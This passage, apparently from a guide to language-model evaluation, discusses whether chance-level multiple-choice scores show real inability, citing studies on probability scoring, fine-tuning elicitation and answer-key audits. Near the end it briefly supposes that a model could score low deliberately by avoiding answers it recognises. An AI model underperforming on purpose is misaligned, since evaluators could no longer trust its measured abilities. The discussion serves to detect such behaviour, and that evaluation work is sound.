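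A model's statement that it is guessing is weak evidence that its answer is random. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) collected answers that models had described as random or as lacking any basis. On five tests of social bias, such answers from a 70-billion-parameter model scored between 70% and 98% on a measure where truly random answers would score 50%.

Free-response tests allow a more generous rule. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) counts a piece of knowledge as accessible if the model answers correctly at least once across 30 paraphrases and several other settings. Some questions never got a correct answer, so the rule distinguishes between questions. It would not work on four-option questions, where repeated guessing nearly always produces the right answer at least once.

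### The probability of the right answer

A model can give the correct option more than a 25% chance without ranking it first. For each item, the evaluator can calculate the correct option's share of the probability that the model gives to the four options. If the answer key is balanced, this share should average 25% for a model with no useful information. An average of 31% across the 200 items, with a standard error of one or two points, would be evidence of partial knowledge that the accuracy score of 25% does not reflect.

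This check works only if the model can connect each answer with its letter. Otherwise, the letter probabilities don't show what it knows. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, scored MMLU in the letter format with a continuous, probability-based measure, and performance still rose sharply above a certain amount of training compute. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, also found a sudden rise on MMLU with a probability-based measure. The evaluator should therefore repeat the check in the completion format.

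Studying models' hidden states has been less informative. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) trained probes on these states to predict whether a model would fail a question and the type of failure. The probes predicted failure better than chance, but less well than the failure rate of five other models on the same question did. They did not reliably identify the type of failure, since only one of eight tests gave a significant result, about what chance would produce.

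### Easier items, other formats and written reasoning

Easy questions in the same format show whether a model can take the test at all. *CARTE* separates easy questions from hard ones by the share of the 32 models that answered them correctly, which is at least 80% for Easy and generally less than 40% for Hard. The table shows accuracy in percent when models were given no worked examples, and its last column covers all the questions.

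| Model | Easy | Hard | Most frequent letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claire-7B | 27.5 | 20.6 | D (56%) |
| CroissantLLM Chat | 25.4 | 17.2 | C (48%) |
| Gemma-4-E2B, instruction-trained | 94.7 | 19.2 | B and C (24% each) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-trained | 93.2 | 14.9 | B (28%) |

Claire-7B and Gemma both score about 20% on the Hard questions, but for different reasons. Gemma can use the format and has learned a lot about France, so its low Hard score reflects the difficulty of those questions. Claire-7B does badly on nearly everything, so its Hard score is little evidence of how difficult the questions are or how much it has learned about their content. Its Easy score is slightly too high to be luck, though, so it must have learned something.

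Llama's 14.9% is too far below 20% to be luck. The Hard questions are ones that these same models tended to get wrong, which pulls their scores down. Llama also chose "I don't know" on 11% of all the questions, which never counts as correct.

The Hard questions are answerable, since three stronger models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash) scored between 68% and 89% on them. Gemini 3.8 Flash may have had an advantage, because an earlier Gemini model wrote the questions.

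An evaluator can also make the hard questions easier, for example by showing part of a solution, as van Adrichem and colleagues did in their hint experiments, or modify the whole test. *NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition* (2025) compared models of 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters on MMLU and on a modified version of it. Scores on the original were mostly noise, but scores on the modified version increased with model size and differed between designs of the same size. A small model trained on knowledge-rich text also scored higher on the modified version than one trained only on web pages.

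Whether a model can retrieve a fact can depend on the question format. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when a model in training could retrieve the same facts in different kinds of task. The model could complete sentences with them after 70,000 steps, answer open questions after 85,000 and answer multiple-choice questions after 99,000. Multiple-choice questions with a negation took 868,000 steps. Someone who used only multiple-choice questions to test the model after 80,000 steps would have concluded that it had not learned these facts. This fits the results of Gu and colleagues, in which the weakest base models scored near chance in the letter format but not in the completion format.

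If the hard items need calculation or several steps of inference, the model also needs room to write out its working. Du and colleagues note that researchers thought school mathematics problems were impossible for pretrained language models until they prompted the models to reason step by step. But in preliminary experiments by Tan and colleagues, such reasoning often lowered the accuracy of models with fewer than 4 billion parameters and left more replies that the marking program could not read. It is therefore best to run the 200 items with and without step-by-step reasoning and count the unreadable replies each time.

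### Training the model on a few examples

Fine-tuning, which is brief further training on solved examples, can show whether a model that fails a test is close to passing it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried this on 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, every Pythia model scored at chance on MMLU, so there was no sign that the larger ones knew more. They then fine-tuned all 56 models on about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests. After this, Pythia's scores rose with training compute much as those of Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 did.

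They also measured how much training compute a model needed before its MMLU score began to rise above chance. Without fine-tuning, models needed about 10²² operations, roughly the amount used to train Pythia-6.9B. After fine-tuning on 64,000 questions, they needed about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly the amount used to train Pythia-410M.

The models probably learned more about the format than about the subjects. The 100,000 questions contain about 30 million tokens, a ten-thousandth of the text Pythia had already been trained on. The comparison between older and newer models also supports this. Models trained after November 2023 scored 12 points higher on ARC-Challenge in the letter format than older models with the same compute. The difference was 0.1 points in the completion format and 1.4 points in the letter format after fine-tuning.

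*Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (2023) reports a similar gain for OpenLLaMA 3B, from 26.5% to 43.1% on MMLU after training on MMLU's training set. But the model's score on ARC's Easy Set fell from 69.6% to 58.9%, so fine-tuning can also hide abilities. When the training data included the test questions, the MMLU score rose to 87.3%. The fine-tuning examples must therefore be different from the test items.

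Snell and colleagues fine-tuned copies of OpenLLaMA, saved at different points in its original training, on MMLU questions. The weakest copies still scored near chance, while stronger ones rose above it. With more fine-tuning examples, weaker copies did too. On some tests, a few hundred examples were enough to show this effect.

The floor also rose slightly, which Snell and colleagues attributed mostly to trivial features of the training examples. A rise from 25% to 28% is therefore poor evidence of hidden knowledge. A larger rise could come from the model learning to exploit clues in the answer options, so the evaluator should also test the fine-tuned model on the options without the questions.

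Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, need only one solved example. Their method uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat replies that earn a reward:

1. They reward the model for solving a single labeled example, which teaches it what kind of answer the test expects.
2. They let it answer the test questions many times, without the key, and reward the answer it gives most often to each question.

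Wang and Heckel compared the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other researchers had trained to reason. In the originally reported results, those versions scored 27 points higher on average. After Wang and Heckel applied their method to all the models, the gap almost disappeared. One version, trained on the output of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, kept its lead, so some of the difference was real. They used half of the questions for training and the other half for a separate check, and the scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

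These were free-response mathematics tests, and the second step could fail on our 200 items because it rewards the most frequent answer even when that answer is wrong. It would reinforce the mistakes on the 60 misleading items, and on the 120 guessed items it would reward whichever option came up most often by chance.

The number of examples a model needs also helps show whether it had a skill before fine-tuning. *No Second Run* (2026) fine-tunes different base models on the same data and finds that most scores rise roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. It then compares how much data each model needs to reach the same score. A model that goes from 25% to 40% after 300 examples probably had most of the skill already, while one that needs 300,000 examples may have learned the skill from the training.

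### Checking the answer key

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues audited the answer keys of 15 popular tests. They gave 3,662 questions from these tests to several strong models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed 662 questions as contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise flawed. More than half of these came from one test about images. In the other 14 tests, they removed 310 of 3,062 questions (10%) and corrected the answers to 26 more.

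The share of flawed questions varied widely between tests. Researchers removed 26 of 300 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, including one that contradicts itself about whether a farm has ten stalls or twenty. They removed only 2 of 270 questions from MMLU's high-school mathematics test, including one that asks about a curve but omits its equations. For most of the tests, flawed questions accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures. But on most of the cleaned tests, no model got every question right.

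The audit covers mostly easy tests, and faults may be more common among questions that models get wrong. Almeida Carneiro and colleagues sent 190 *CARTE* questions back to human reviewers because fewer than 10% of the models had answered them correctly. The reviewers rejected 41 (22%), usually because statistical sources conflicted or more than one answer was defensible.

Faults at that rate can't explain a score of 25% by themselves. If the key were wrong on 22% of our 200 items, a model that knew every answer would still score 78%. But choosing items because a strong model missed them raises the share with wrong keys. Suppose 2% of the items in a 10,000-item test have wrong keys, and the model misses all 200 of those and 3% of the rest. It then misses 494 items, and about 40% of them have wrong keys.

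Reviewers should check the items the model got right, where a faulty key may have given it credit, as well as those it got wrong. Checking only the wrong ones can only raise its score. Suppose reviewers check the 67 items that our model never got right, throw out four, and decide that the model's answer was correct on eight others. Its score rises to 58 of 196, or 29.6%, which is still not significantly above chance. Reviewers can still miss faults, and an audit like that of Vendrow and colleagues misses any flawed question on which all the models agree with the key.

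### Does a chance score show inability?

Researchers disagree about what scores like these show. Some take a chance score as good evidence that a model cannot do the task under the tested conditions. Most people use a model as released, so they care about how it performs with an ordinary prompt. Fine-tuning changes the model and may give it a new ability. There is also always another prompt to try, so if untested prompts were a reason for doubt, nobody could conclude that a model lacks an ability.

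In the mental-rotation tests of Tan and colleagues, the models stayed near chance even with reordered options and after a preliminary search for better prompts. They did well on vocabulary and mathematics questions in the same format, so a problem with the answer letters or the marking is unlikely to explain the near-chance scores.

On the other view, a model that scores at chance on one test may still have the ability the test is meant to measure. The Pythia models are the clearest case, because all of them scored at chance and many did much better after practice with the format. *No Second Run* therefore recommends testing a model in several ways and taking its best score, since the aim is to measure what the model can do rather than how well it handles one format. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, recommend training every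 model on the task before testing it, because released models differ in how well prepared they are.

An evaluator who tries several methods and reports the best score tends to pick a method that benefited from lucky guesses. To avoid this, the evaluator could choose the method using half of the items and measure its score on the other half.

Much of the disagreement is about how often a capable model would score at chance on the test. Suppose the model seemed equally likely beforehand to have the skill or lack it, and that a model without the skill would certainly score at chance. If a capable model would also do so 30% of the time, a chance-level score lowers the probability that the model has the skill from 50% to 0.3/1.3, or 23%. If earlier checks have reduced that 30% to 2%, the probability falls to about 2%. The risk of missing a real ability is high for a small base model in the letter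 format, and much lower for a model that gets 95% of the easy items right in the same format.

On the first view, an evaluator can say that a model lacks a capability if the claim names the conditions: the prompt, the format, how much reasoning the model was allowed and the margin around chance. For our 200 items, the 90% interval is plus or minus five points, which would justify claiming that accuracy was within six points of chance. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* makes the more cautious claim that two small models were not significantly above chance.

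On the second view, a report can say without qualification that a model lacks a capability only if serious attempts to elicit it, including fine-tuning, have failed, and the same methods have been shown to work on a model known to have it. Even then, a better method may overturn the conclusion. This stricter standard makes more sense when missing a capability would have serious consequences. Snell and colleagues give the example of policymakers who need time to prepare for dangerous abilities in future models. Anyone who can fine-tune a model could bring out an ability that an ordinary prompt does not.

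A model could also score low deliberately. To score reliably below chance this way, it would have to recognize the right answers and avoid them, so such a score would reveal knowledge unless misleading distractors or faulty answer keys explained it.

Suppose our model gets 90% of the easy items right but scores no higher than 29% on the 200 hard ones, even with written reasoning or a few hundred training examples. On either view, these results would support the claim that it cannot answer most of the hard items with the methods tried, but not the claim that it knows none of the answers, because it gave 15 of them without seeing any options.
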